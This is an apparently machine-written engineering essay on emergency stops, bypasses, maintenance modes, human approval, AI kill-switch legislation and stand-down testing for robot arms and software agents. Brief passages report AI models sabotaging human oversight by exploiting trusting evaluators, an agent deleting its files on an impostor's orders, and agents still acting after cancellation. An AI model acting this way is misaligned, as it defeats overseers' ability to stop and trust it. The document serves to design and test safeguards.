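The lamps work in opposite ways so that a dead bulb never makes the cell look safer than it is. Each lamp should respond to the interlock's actual settings, not the switch position. Otherwise, a broken wire between the switch and the interlock could leave the lamp on while the interlock still waits.

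Some jobs require both suspending an interlock and slowing the machine. In the manual mode of an industrial robot, the gate interlock does not stop the machine, so a technician can work inside the fence. The robot moves at no more than 0.25 m/s, and only while the technician holds down a switch. Separate controls are better than a single "maintenance" button, which would also disable the light curtain when a technician only wants slower arms.

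### Allowing bypasses only when the hazard is low

The Large Hadron Collider has a system that removes the beam when something goes wrong. Operators can never mask some of its inputs, and they can mask the others only while the beam is too weak to damage the machine. If the beam exceeds that limit, the masks stop working and the interlocks take effect again. Sakharov gives the energy stored in a beam as the number of protons multiplied by the energy of each, so the number of protons permitted under the limit has to fall as the energy of each rises.

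This is a good model for other sites because the bypass depends on a measurement as well as a promise to be careful. At the robot site, a technician could mask a cell's light curtain only while all four arms stay below 0.25 m/s. If any arm went faster, the mask would lapse and the curtain would stop the cell. For the invoice agents, an engineer could mask the check on unusual payments only while the payment server limits the agents to £50 a day. Nobody should be able to mask the measurement itself, and the learned controller should have no access to it.

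A stricter policy allows no bypass, even in an emergency. This makes most sense where a machine stores so much energy that nobody could correct a mistake in time. *The FLARE Facility* (Ji, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of this scale, a plasma experiment at Princeton whose capacitor bank stores about 6.3 megajoules. That is roughly 200 times the energy of its predecessor's bank and about as much as 1.5 kg of TNT releases. The paper lists a machine-protection interlock among the facility's main systems.

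Without a bypass, one broken sensor can keep a machine off until someone repairs it. A site can reduce this problem by fitting three sensors and tripping the machine when any two signal a trip. If a disconnected sensor counts as a trip signal, the machine can run while one sensor is away for repair, and either of the other two can still stop it. Spurious trips are more likely until the third sensor is back.

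If an arm has pinned someone and the interlock has latched, the policy also has to give rescuers a way to move the arm. A mechanical brake release lets them do this by hand, with the motors still off.

### When a learned controller needs a maintenance mode

The mode is useful when a fault would do more harm than usual, or when one is more likely. At the robot site, that covers at least five occasions:

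- A person enters the cell.
- The arms receive new weights.
- The policy retrains while in service, as in Neural Simplex, so there may be no installation step to remind anyone to be careful.
- Someone replaces or moves a sensor. A camera that is 2 degrees out of line misplaces an object 1.5 m away by about 5 cm.
- An arm trips and nobody can explain why. The cause may still be present.

For one cell of four arms, the mode could have these settings:

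1. A limiter outside the learned controller caps every arm at 0.25 m/s.
2. The cell interlock ignores restraint signals, so it no longer waits for an arm's own interlock.
3. A fault on any arm stops all four.
4. Every trip latches.

The second setting matters most when several things fail together. Suppose an arm is moving at 0.25 m/s when its limiter fails and the policy starts to accelerate it at 4 m/s². The arm's own interlock sends a restraint signal but doesn't stop it. Under the normal rules, the cell interlock's stop takes effect after a total delay of 190 ms, and the arm travels 22 cm from the start of the fault. In maintenance mode, the delay is 100 ms and the distance is 9 cm. The distance falls by about 60%, more than the delay, which falls by almost half, because the arm keeps speeding up during the delay.

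Before making a wide stop easier to trigger, the designer has to confirm that it is safe. The NFPA record includes an electrical code rule that waives overload protection, though not short-circuit protection, where cutting the power would be dangerous, such as for fire pumps and the magnets that cranes use to lift metal. An arm that would drop its load when the power goes off poses much the same danger as the magnet, so a fault elsewhere in the cell should make that arm stop under control and keep its grip.

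If the cells share a conveyor, the wide stop could also start the cascade described earlier, so the site should use the mode only if the conveyor can slow down before the other arms trip.

### What the mode costs

Suppose one arm in a cell gets new weights, and the cell spends the next 24 hours in maintenance mode. As before, each arm normally has one spurious trip per 100 hours. Assume that the tighter limits make these trips four times as common and that each restart takes 10 minutes.

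| | Normal settings | Maintenance mode |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious trips per arm | 1 in 100 hours | 1 in 25 hours |
| Spurious trips in the cell per day | 0.96 | 3.84 |
| Arms stopped by each trip | 1 | 4 |
| Running time lost per day | 0.16 arm-hours | 2.56 arm-hours |

The extra stops use 2.4 arm-hours a day, or 2.5% of the cell's 96. If repairs after a collision would take 200 arm-hours, the wider stops recover that time by preventing one collision in every 83 days of use.

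The speed cap reduces output far more. If the arms normally move at 1 m/s and spend half of each work cycle moving, a cap of 0.25 m/s makes the cycle 2.5 times as long. The cell then loses 60% of its daily output, or about 58 arm-hours. So when the cell is empty and fenced, it may be better to leave out the cap and keep the other settings. The distance at which the cell interlock can still back up a failed arm interlock then falls from 0.57 to 0.32 m, and the cell loses only 2.4 arm-hours a day.

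When a person is inside, the speed cap is essential if the arms have to move, but often they don't. During a 30-minute repair, running all four arms at the capped speed loses 1.2 arm-hours of output, while switching them off loses 2. Because capping saves only 0.8 arm-hours, the site should switch the arms off unless the job requires them to move. Electrical safety practice is likewise to disconnect the supply first and work on live equipment only when there is a good reason.

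The time lost to extra stops also depends on how the site introduces new weights. If it puts them on one arm in each of three cells, as in the staged rollout described earlier, all three cells need the mode, and the loss rises to about 7 arm-hours a day. A site that can't accept that loss could start with one arm in one cell and spread the weights across cells later.

### Entering and leaving the mode

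The moment of switching needs its own rules. Sakharov argues that safety at the LHC depends on the transitions between operating states as well as on the states themselves, and notes that the access system there ties entry to the state of the accelerator. For the robot cell, a safe order of entry would be:

1. The arms slow to below 0.25 m/s, which takes 0.15 seconds from 1 m/s. If the tighter limit applied before this, it would trip the cell immediately.
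2. The cell interlock switches to the maintenance settings and confirms that they are active.
3. The lamp outside the cell lights up, and the gate unlocks.

When maintenance mode ends, everyone leaves and the gate locks before the settings relax. If each person takes a key from a panel at the gate, and the mode can't end until every key is back, a second technician hidden behind a robot arm stays protected.

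This order also guards against people forgetting to switch the mode on, because they can't open the gate without it. New weights need a different trigger. The software that loads them already records a checksum, so it can request the mode whenever the checksum changes. A policy that retrains while running should trigger the same request before it regains control.

Forgetting to switch the mode off is less dangerous but may be more common. Consulting-Specifying Engineer notes that the status indicator on electrical equipment should prevent this in theory, but that anecdotally the mode is often left on and causes nuisance trips. These trips may eventually lead to a bypass.

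A timer is the obvious remedy, but it should never restore the normal settings by itself. Ending a maintenance mode weakens protection, possibly while someone is still in the cell, whereas ending a bypass restores it. When the timer runs out, it can sound an alarm and prompt someone to extend or end the mode. If nobody responds within, say, five minutes, the cell makes a controlled stop and stays stopped.

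After a repair, the cell can return to normal in one step once everyone is out and someone has checked the work. After a model change, a staged return is better. The site can raise the speed cap first, to 0.5 m/s and then to 1 m/s, because the cap disrupts operation the most. It can restore the restraint signals last, since ignoring them disrupts operation very little. Changing one setting at a time also makes it easier to tell which change caused any new trips.

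The site still has to decide how long each stage lasts. If an arm with new weights runs for 24 hours without a dangerous fault, the true rate could still be as high as one in 8 hours, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a flaw that causes a dangerous fault once in 500 hours would take about 1,500 hours without such a fault, or two months of continuous running on a single arm. Few sites will wait that long at reduced speed, but a site that kept the wider stops for two months would lose about 150 arm-hours, less than it would lose from the single collision in the example. The site should count running hours rather than calendar days, because an idle arm provides no evidence about its weights.

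## Deciding what people approve, stop and restart

The time available is a good basis for dividing decisions between people and interlocks. A person is too slow to stop an arm heading for its boundary, but can take days to decide when a new policy should leave maintenance mode.

### Dividing decisions by the time available

| When | Who decides | What happens at the robot site |
|---|---|---|
| Before operation | People | They set the trip limits, zones, bypass rules and emergency responses |
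| During a fast fault | The interlock alone | It stops the arm, then reports what it did |
| During a slow or unclear fault | A person, choosing among prepared responses | The operator slows the arm, slows the conveyor or stops the cell |
| After a stop | People | They find the cause, check the repair and authorise the reset |

A person should be part of the decision only if the process can wait for the slowest realistic response. That wait includes the time a person needs to notice the alarm, leave other work, understand the problem and choose an action, and the time the action takes to work. In the Iberian blackout, the last 38 seconds were too short for manual voltage control.

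Suppose an arm's gearbox is heating up and will reach its temperature limit in 15 minutes. Slowing the arm stops the rise within 2 minutes. The operator's screen offers the three responses in the table. If nobody has chosen one after 12 minutes, the interlock slows the arm, which stops the rise at least a minute before the limit. The site therefore doesn't depend on the operator's response, though the operator may find a better one.

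Everyone has to know in advance what happens when nobody answers. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) gives an early example from London's Metropolitan Railway. Staff near an obstruction clipped small explosive charges to the rail, and the wheels of an approaching train set them off. Under the 1898 rule book, the driver then had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

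The passenger alarm on current British trains applies the brakes automatically when the train is at a platform. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or carry on to the next platform, where passengers can get off safely.

People who pull an alarm or press a stop button need to know at once that it has worked, even if the response takes time. At Holland Park station in 2013, smoke filled a London Underground carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw little or no response and couldn't open the doors, so about thirteen climbed out onto the track. If a technician's stop button starts a slow, controlled stop, a light or spoken message should immediately confirm that the button has worked.

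### Approving actions in advance

A software agent can ask for approval before an action, or a person can review its work at intervals. Stanford Law School's post *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* criticises University of California, Berkeley guidance that recommends checkpoints after a set time or number of calls to other software, arguing that the agent may already have made the decisions that matter by then. The post recommends requiring approval before specified risky actions instead.

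The criticism is fair for actions that nobody can undo. If a person reviews an invoice agent after every 50 calls, the agent could send a wrong payment on the third call. But checkpoints take less effort and are good enough for work that is easy to reverse, such as drafting a letter. The post's author is promoting his own list of 48 controls and reports no tests of them.

In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested human approval in a simulation of a robot arm on a mobile base. Separate software checked each action against rules, asked for human approval where the rules required it, and monitored the robot while it moved. They then removed one part of the software at a time.

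| Version | Unauthorised actions blocked | Violations detected during operation |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 97.2% | 58.5% |
| Without human approval | 79.3% | 60.5% |
| Without monitoring during operation | 97.2% | 0% |

Removing human approval let through more actions that should never have started, but did not clearly affect fault detection once the robot was moving. Approval and monitoring therefore caught different problems, which supports having people approve actions before they start and using an interlock while they run.

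The simulation drew approvals at random, and the test measured whether the software blocked requests without approval. No people took part, so the result is not evidence about human judgement. An operator who approved every request without reviewing it would remove the benefit.

### How reliably people use a stop

People may fail to press even an obvious stop button. Early on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his clothing tightened around his throat. Perez reports that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

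The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The reminders may have helped, but two incidents are too few to tell, and two minutes is still far too slow for most machine faults.

Training doesn't remove the problem. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but the Flight Safety Foundation reported in 2017 that they do so in only about 3% of cases. Most of the landings they continue probably end safely, which may teach them that continuing is acceptable. An operator who has restarted an arm fifty times without trouble could learn the same lesson.

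Operators can also mistake a new fault for a familiar one. In 2014, operators at a DuPont chemical plant in Texas attributed several high-pressure alarms to a long-standing condensation problem. The cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. At a site where most trips are spurious, operators who assume a trip is spurious will usually be right, so they can easily miss a dangerous exception.

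People tend to accept an automated system's answer when it is wrong, and some override it when it is right. Their attention fades when they watch a process that rarely needs them. Perez cites Ben Green's study of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Green concluded that people cannot do the checking those policies rely on. In experiments, AI models that tried to sabotage human oversight succeeded partly because the evaluators became inattentive and trusting.

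Showing operators the sensor readings first may reduce this over-trust. They could record a likely cause before they see the software's diagnosis, then compare the two. This takes longer, so it suits a restart better than a fault in progress.

### Clearing a queue of stopped arms

Suppose glossy boxes make all twelve arms trip, and the operator needs three minutes to review each one. If the operator handles them separately, the last arm waits 36 minutes. The site loses

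3 × (1 + 2 + … + 12) = 234 arm-minutes

or 3.9 arm-hours. If the software recognises that the trips have one cause and presents them together, a single three-minute review could release all twelve arms, at a cost of 0.6 arm-hours.

Grouping is risky if one arm also has a fault of its own. For example, arm 7 might have tripped because of the glossy boxes and then damaged its brake while stopping. It is safer to review the shared cause once and then spend 30 seconds checking each arm. The last arm then waits 9 minutes, and the site loses 1.25 arm-hours, which is still about a third of the loss from separate reviews.

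The operator should also fix the shared cause before restarting anything, or the queue will refill when the next glossy box arrives. An arm that has trapped someone should never be in this queue.

Approval requests also form queues. An operator who needs three minutes for each request can handle at most 20 an hour, but if requests arrive at random, delays become long well below that rate.

| Requests per hour | Average wait before a review starts |
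|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 minutes |
| 16 | 6 minutes |
| 19 | 28.5 minutes |

Real waits would be longer whenever one event triggers several requests at once. The site should therefore ask for approval less often than the operator could handle in theory. If the invoice agents make 19 payments an hour but only 10 exceed £500, requiring approval only above that amount cuts the average wait from 28.5 minutes to 1.5. A strict limit on total payments can cover the smaller ones.

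Unanswered requests should expire without approval. If they went through automatically after a delay, an agent could get a payment approved by flooding the operator with requests.

### Who may stop and who may restart

A useful starting rule is that a trip needs no approval but a person must approve the restart, because a mistaken restart can repeat the accident, while a mistaken trip usually just loses some output.

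The rule also means that people can stop something without knowing the cause. In July 2026, Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion into its systems without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later, and waiting for that answer would have let the agents continue until then.

The main objection is that stopping can be expensive or dangerous. An abrupt halt at a chemical plant can cause the release the operator wanted to prevent. Qin and colleagues chose to halt every action if their checking software fails, and acknowledge that this could cause failures in time-critical work.

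Under California's refinery rules, any employee may recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, but only the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order it. This protects the plant from an unsafe shutdown, but it delays the shutdown while the employee convinces the operator.

The objection is strong against a button that cuts the power immediately, but much weaker against one that starts a sequence engineers have already checked, because the person pressing it doesn't have to choose the sequence. Anyone at the robot site could safely press a button that slows an arm, keeps its grip and then applies the brakes. At a chemical plant, the equivalent might close the feed and leave the cooling on.

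Open access still leads to some misuse. One British train operator counted 219 malicious uses of the passenger alarm in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Railways penalise improper use instead of removing the alarms. A factory can do the same, as long as it never punishes anyone for an honest mistake.

People can also make a stopped machine dangerous again. In July 2013, an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The hand brakes were too weak to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes that a running locomotive kept pressurized. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure then leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died.

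Anyone who approaches a stopped machine needs to know what is keeping it safe. For example, if an arm's gripper needs power to hold a heavy part, the power switch should have a sign with that warning.

The rule about restarts also needs exceptions. A cooling pump should restart by itself after a brief power cut, because leaving it off is dangerous. A fallback controller can also return control automatically after a harmless disturbance, as described earlier. The rule should therefore require a person's approval only for returning control to the learned controller after a latched trip.

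### Evidence for a restart

The evidence needed to stop a system can differ from the evidence needed to restart it. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, within days of its second fatal crash and before anyone had established the cause. It lifted the order 20 months later, on evidence that the risk was gone, after specifying the repairs each aircraft needed before flying again. According to Perez, the grounding order set no date for a return and did not require the accident investigation to finish first.

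The same criterion applies to a robot arm. If the arm shut down after misjudging the distance to glossy boxes, the site could restart it once a test with glossy boxes shows that it now measures distances correctly, even if nobody knows which weights caused the error.

A restart request should record the reason for the trip, what has changed, how someone tested the change, and who approved it. After a serious trip, someone other than the person who made the repair should approve the restart, much as ATLAS involves both an expert and a shift leader.

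Software agents also need a way to verify who is giving orders. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges on the orders of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A site can still let many people stop the agent if unverified requests only pause it. Deleting files, transferring access and restarting should require proof of identity, checked by software outside the agent.

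### Incidents that nobody stopped

Perez studied about 1,400 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses, to find out how often a harmful AI system has a stop that someone could use. Two language models from rival companies classified each report independently. Perez settled their disagreements using rules fixed beforehand and personally reviewed the hardest cases. Removing reports in which AI was incidental left 1,213.

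Nothing stopped the system in 972 of them, or 80%. In 340 of those, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop would have been possible but a necessary part was missing.

| Type of case | Authority to stop was missing | Technology to stop was missing |
|---|---|---|
| All 632 cases | 506 | 126 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 |

The last two rows overlap. Agentic systems here are those that pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision, including driverless cars and patrolling robots. For these systems, usually nobody had built a way to stop the harm in time. For false information, fraud and biased decisions, a technical way to stop the harm usually existed, but nobody had clear authority to require its use.

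Built-in technical stops accounted for only 32 of the 241 cases in which something stopped the system. Companies, regulators and courts stopped it in most of the others. This is weak evidence against interlocks, because an interlock that prevents an accident rarely produces a report. For the same reason, the 80% figure is not the failure rate of stops in general.

The classifications are also uncertain. The two models agreed in only about 60% of cases on whether a stop was feasible. Perez's rules counted harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as lacking authority, although reliable screening of that content isn't technically feasible either. The overall split of 506 to 126 depends heavily on that choice. The rows for physical harm and agentic systems should depend on it less, but they contain few cases.

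### What the law requires

Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping. Of those, only the laws in the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam provide a way to stop a running AI system. The table compares these three laws with the main American proposal.

| Law | Status in October 2026 | What it says about stopping |
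|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Enacted, but its high-risk duties do not yet apply | People overseeing a high-risk system must be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state |
| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | In force | The head of any central government agency may require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | In force since March 2026 | After a serious incident, developers and providers must act to fix, suspend or recall the system, and agencies may require suspension |
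| US AI Kill Switch Act | A House bill introduced in July 2026 | Large developers would have to maintain ways to stop their models, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order their use |

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has moved its duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 14 of the AI Act will then require a stop button or a similar procedure. But the Act does not define a safe state or say who may order a halt and on what evidence. No public authority can operate the button. An organisation using the system must suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk, but the organisation itself decides whether there is such a reason.

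Designers will therefore have to make these choices without more detailed rules. The site should write down its safe state for each task, name the people who may order a stop, and specify the evidence they need. The earlier sections supply most of that information.

The American bill goes further in some ways. It covers stopping a model from producing output, ending access, suspending a particular pattern of use, and shutting a system down. It would also require developers to preserve the model's weights and operating records after an ordered stop. It doesn't specify the order in which to apply these measures.

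ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* describes two more proposals from September 2026. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the US standards institute develop standards for controlling AI agents. A congressman introduced an AI Emergency Button Act on 24 September, eight days after the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill of the same name. None of these bills is law. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September covers controls and audits but has no provision for halting a system.

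### One switch or several

Some of the critics ITPro quotes doubt that a universal switch is practical. Charlotte Wilson of Check Point points out that AI runs on phones, laptops and data-centre networks, and that someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down. Gary Barlet of Illumio warns that a sudden stop could disrupt every business that relies on the model. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security accepts that a switch would not cover every risk, but argues that it would set a minimum emergency standard for developers. All three work for companies that sell security products, so they are not neutral.

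Perez describes the feasibility problem in more detail, listing six points where a person can interrupt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors, and the power supply. Different companies often control these points. Stopping the model leaves earlier instructions running, while stopping the program leaves the model available to everyone else. None of these stops recalls a payment the agent has already sent.

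Delegation creates another gap. As Stanford Law School notes, stopping an agent does not stop other agents to which it has already given work.

A stop can also cut off more than it needs to. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from two of its models. The order covered a zone that had no switch, because Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A method of bypassing Anthropic's safeguards had prompted the order, and full access returned on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter to block that method.

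That episode also shows why people disagree about who should hold the authority. Anthropic said the known bypass was narrow and had caused no demonstrated harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a clear legal process based on technical facts. The government published no specific finding, so outsiders had little basis for judging which side was right.

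The developer knows the model best but loses money when it stops, which creates a conflict of interest if the developer makes the decision. A public agency doesn't have that conflict, but it may lack the technical knowledge or act too late. Even a single agency would have to contact every company involved, put their actions in the right order and confirm that each had worked. Dividing the job among several agencies would make coordination harder.

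Perez proposes that each company maintain a way to stop the part it controls, under a joint plan agreed before deployment. In an emergency, an agency could order the companies that supply computing and connections to interrupt a specific activity. Each order would give reasons, set conditions for restarting, and expire unless the agency renewed it. This division of responsibility is sensible, though nobody has tested it on a large agent system. Voluntary cooperation is a poor substitute. When companies worked together against the Conficker computer worm from 2008, one participant said the group could not force members to act because they would leave.

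The two sides disagree partly because "one switch" can mean one mechanism or one command. A single command can stop an agent that is spread across several companies, which a single mechanism can't do, but only if the command reaches a separate mechanism at each company and each mechanism confirms that it has acted.

At the site with the invoice agents, the command could first make the payment server refuse new requests, because money is the hardest thing to recover. It could then cancel pending payments, stop any agents that had received delegated work, and end the main program. Cutting the power first could destroy the records that investigators need, and it would not cancel payments waiting on another company's server.

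The twelve arms are simpler because the owner controls every relay, so one button can stop them all. But if their policy runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier or a government could also stop it without warning. Each arm then needs an on-site fallback controller that can put down its load without the supplier's model.

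## Testing that the stop works and keeps working

An interlock may go months without having to act, so a fault in it can stay hidden until it is needed. Engineers look for such faults with proof tests, which Lundteigen and Rausand's *Testing and Maintenance* defines as carefully planned periodic tests meant to reveal every hidden dangerous fault in each channel (one path from sensor to actuator).

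### A test sequence for the robot site

Testing is easiest when it starts with single parts and works up to the whole site, because an early failure is then simple to locate. Most of these tests use fault injection, which means causing a fault on purpose.

1. Test each sensor and actuator alone. If two relays in series can each cut an arm's power, opening both together would hide one that has welded shut.
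2. Time the whole chain under load. Give one arm its heaviest payload, keep the other eleven running, and move the boundary into open space so that a failure does no damage. A test program then drives the arm at the boundary at 1 m/s and accelerates it at 4 m/s². A separate camera should show that it stops within 0.32 m of the trip point. Worn brakes that slow the arm at 4 m/s² instead of 5 would add about 5 cm without changing the delay, so the test has to measure distance as well as time.
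3. Disconnect each restraint signal, then hold it on. With an arm's signal missing, the cell interlock should command a stop 10 ms after it detects the fault. With the signal held on and the arm's own relay blocked, it should do so after 100 ms. Twelve arm signals and three cell signals make 30 tests.
4. Cause a fault that all the arms share. For example, load the same 10 cm calibration error into all twelve interlocks and check that the light curtain still detects an arm that goes too far. Then make three arms trip within 10 seconds and check that the site interlock escalates.
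5. Test the maintenance mode in both positions. A fault on one arm should stop all four arms in the cell when the mode is on, and only that arm when it is off. The lamp should still show the true setting after someone disconnects the switch.
6. Test the human reset. Trip an arm, leave the fault in place, and ask an operator who doesn't know the cause to restart it. The latch should hold, even after a power cut. Once the operator has cleared the fault and reset the latch, the arm should stay still until someone gives a separate start command.

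TestGuy, a website for electrical testers, recommends a similar pair of tests for breakers that use restraint signals. The tester runs a fault once normally to check the instant trip, then again with a jumper wire that makes the breaker restrain itself, to check the delayed trip. The last step of any test is to remove every jumper, dummy signal and test file so that no interlock is left slow.

### How often to test

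Suppose hidden dangerous failures occur at a constant rate *λ*, and the site tests the interlock every *T* hours. The chance of a failure between two tests is about *λT*, and a failure that occurs then stays hidden for half the interval on average. The average probability that a single channel fails on demand is therefore about

*λT* ÷ 2

If *λ* is one failure in 100,000 hours, yearly testing gives an average of about 4.4% and monthly testing about 0.4%. Process-industry standards sort safety functions into levels by this average. On this measure alone, yearly testing would put the interlock in level 1, the lowest (1% to 10%), and monthly testing would put it in level 2 (0.1% to 1%). Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?* points out that the standard IEC 61511 requires plants to set the test frequency from this calculation.

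According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, the formula assumes that test conditions match those of a real emergency, that the test finds every hidden failure and causes no new ones, and that repairs leave the equipment as good as new. It also leaves out repair time.

In practice, tests often miss faults. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, notes that testing would destroy some parts, such as canisters of explosion-suppressing powder. Other tests would endanger workers or can't be done while the process is running, and some methods miss faults in redundant channels. Even a test that closes a valve completely typically finds only about 70% of its dangerous failures, according to Valve Magazine (2017), and fewer if the valve also has to shut tightly.

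If tests find a fraction *c* of hidden failures, and the rest stay hidden until an overhaul every *O* hours, the average becomes

*cλT* ÷ 2 + (1 − *c*)*λO* ÷ 2

The table uses the same failure rate, with an overhaul every ten years. The approximation slightly overstates the largest figures.

| Hidden failures that tests find | Yearly tests | Monthly tests |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.4% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 8.3% | 4.7% |
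| 70% | 16% | 13% |

Monthly tests that miss one failure in ten are therefore slightly worse than perfect yearly tests. Control Global's *SIS* calculates that when tests find 90% of failures, the missed failures start to dominate once overhauls are more than nine test intervals apart. Beyond that point, finding more of the failures in each test helps more than testing more often.

A full test can be expensive, and stopping and restarting a chemical plant is itself risky. Rausand and Lundteigen describe partial tests that don't require stopping the plant, such as closing a shutdown valve by 15% to see whether it has stuck. The robot site could cut an arm's power during a pause between parcels and check that the brakes clamp, though this wouldn't show that they can stop a loaded arm at speed.

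Suppose a weekly partial test finds 60% of hidden failures and a yearly full test finds the rest. The average probability that the stop fails when needed falls from 4.4% with the yearly test alone to about 1.8%. The site could instead save money by keeping the weekly partial tests and running the full test every two years, which gives about 3.6%.

### What a clean record proves

If an interlock fails on a fraction *p* of demands, the chance that it passes 300 independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 1%. So 300 tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure probability is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a failure. If one of the 300 tests fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%, and the site can discard that result after a repair only if it knows that the repair removed the cause.

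It is easy to conclude too much from a small number of test runs. Khan (2026) calculates in *Stop Means Stop* that, in tests of AI agents, a problem that occurs in 3% of runs has almost a 5% chance of never appearing in 100 runs.

The bound also covers only the conditions tested. Three hundred stops by an arm with an empty gripper are weak evidence about an arm carrying 10 kg. If the site spreads the 300 tests evenly over twelve arms, the 1% bound applies to the average failure probability across the arms. Each arm gets only 25 tests, so the bound for any one arm is about 11%.

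Running many tests in one afternoon also cannot replace regular proof tests. It shows that a working interlock trips, but gives almost no information about how often one breaks while idle. To show with 95% confidence that the hidden failure rate *λ* is no more than one in 100,000 hours, the site would need about 300,000 hours without a hidden failure. Twelve arms running continuously would take almost three years to accumulate those hours.

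### Changes that void earlier results

Some monitors read signals from inside the learned controller, such as its activations. Engineers set the trip threshold using the activations of one particular network. After retraining, the same activations may mean something different, so 300 clean tests with the old weights are weak evidence that the monitor will work with the new ones. A new environment can cause the same problem even if the weights haven't changed. The activation monitor described earlier raised far more false alarms on unfamiliar tasks than its threshold was meant to allow.

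A position limit with its own sensor doesn't depend on the controller's weights. If the designer set the trip point for the worst motion the motors can produce, a new policy can't lengthen the stopping distance, and the earlier test results still hold. A heavier gripper, worn brakes or a moved bench can invalidate those results, so the limit needs retesting after physical changes. New weights can still raise the overall risk if they make the arm reach its limit more often, because a hidden fault in the interlock then has more chances to cause harm.

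Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime* explains that process plants must recalculate their hardware's failure probability when they replace components with different ones, miss proof tests or change the test interval. A cautious site would extend this rule to learned monitors by treating new weights as a changed component.

Replaying recordings of past faults is a fairly easy way to retest an updated monitor. But the recordings contain only situations that the old policy got into, so the site also needs fresh tests with the new policy.

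### Stand-down drills for groups of agents

For software agents, the equivalent of timing the whole chain is a stand-down drill. Homeland Security Newswire describes the drill as a check that an agent told to stop can no longer access systems and has stopped acting. It argues that organisations must run the drill with agents working as a team.

A successful stop command is not enough evidence that a task's actions have stopped. In an example from *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), an operator cancels a task, revokes its token and sees its process end, but another machine can still act on a message the task left in a queue.

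Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, proposes withdrawing an agent's permission halfway through a set of harmless test changes. A version for the invoice agents could work as follows:

1. On a test copy of the payment system, several agents start making dummy payments. One passes work to another agent, one leaves a payment in a queue, and one schedules a payment for ten minutes later.
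2. Halfway through, an operator revokes their access.
3. The payment server's own log, not the agents' status page, shows when the server accepted its last request.
4. Someone checks the queue, scheduled jobs, credentials, delegated tasks and connected services, and keeps watching until the longest delay has passed, which here is at least ten minutes.
5. Agents that work under a separate authorisation should still be running. If they have stopped too, the zone is too wide.

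The measured stop time is the time of the last accepted request, and it depends partly on how the system handles tokens. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) compares two methods. If tokens last five minutes and agents have to renew them, a revoked agent may keep working for up to five minutes. Checking every use against a central record closes that gap but slows every transaction.

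Zhu and Wang allow three results for a stop test: the old authority can no longer cause any new action, it still can, or nobody can tell. A service that doesn't respond gives the third result, however long the operator waits, and a site should treat that result as a failed drill.

Their software tests also show that the block has to be at the destination. An action already under way still went through when the operator only cancelled the task or withdrew the authority at its source. It failed only when the destination itself rejected requests made under the old authority. For the invoice agents, the payment server therefore has to do the blocking. The 17 test cases all ran locally with simulated services, so they confirm the logic but don't show how a commercial payment system would behave.

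Khan tested six widely used frameworks that connect models to their tools and found that a stop can work for one kind of tool but not another. In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a separate thread completed its action after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Asynchronous tools stopped cleanly in the three Python frameworks where he tested them, but not in the JavaScript framework. A drill should therefore include every kind of tool the agents use.

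It should also interrupt several actions at once. Five of the frameworks can pause for human approval before an action, and in all five, another action started in the same step went ahead during the pause. When Khan ran real models on unmodified frameworks, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. He had written the tasks to make this possible. On more natural tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the everyday rate is probably much lower.

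At least one drill should use an agent instructed to keep working after the stop, on an isolated copy of the system, because a cooperative agent won't look for a way around the stop. Voluntary US guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), advises developers to expect agents to find and exploit configuration errors frequently, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

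### Evidence that drills work

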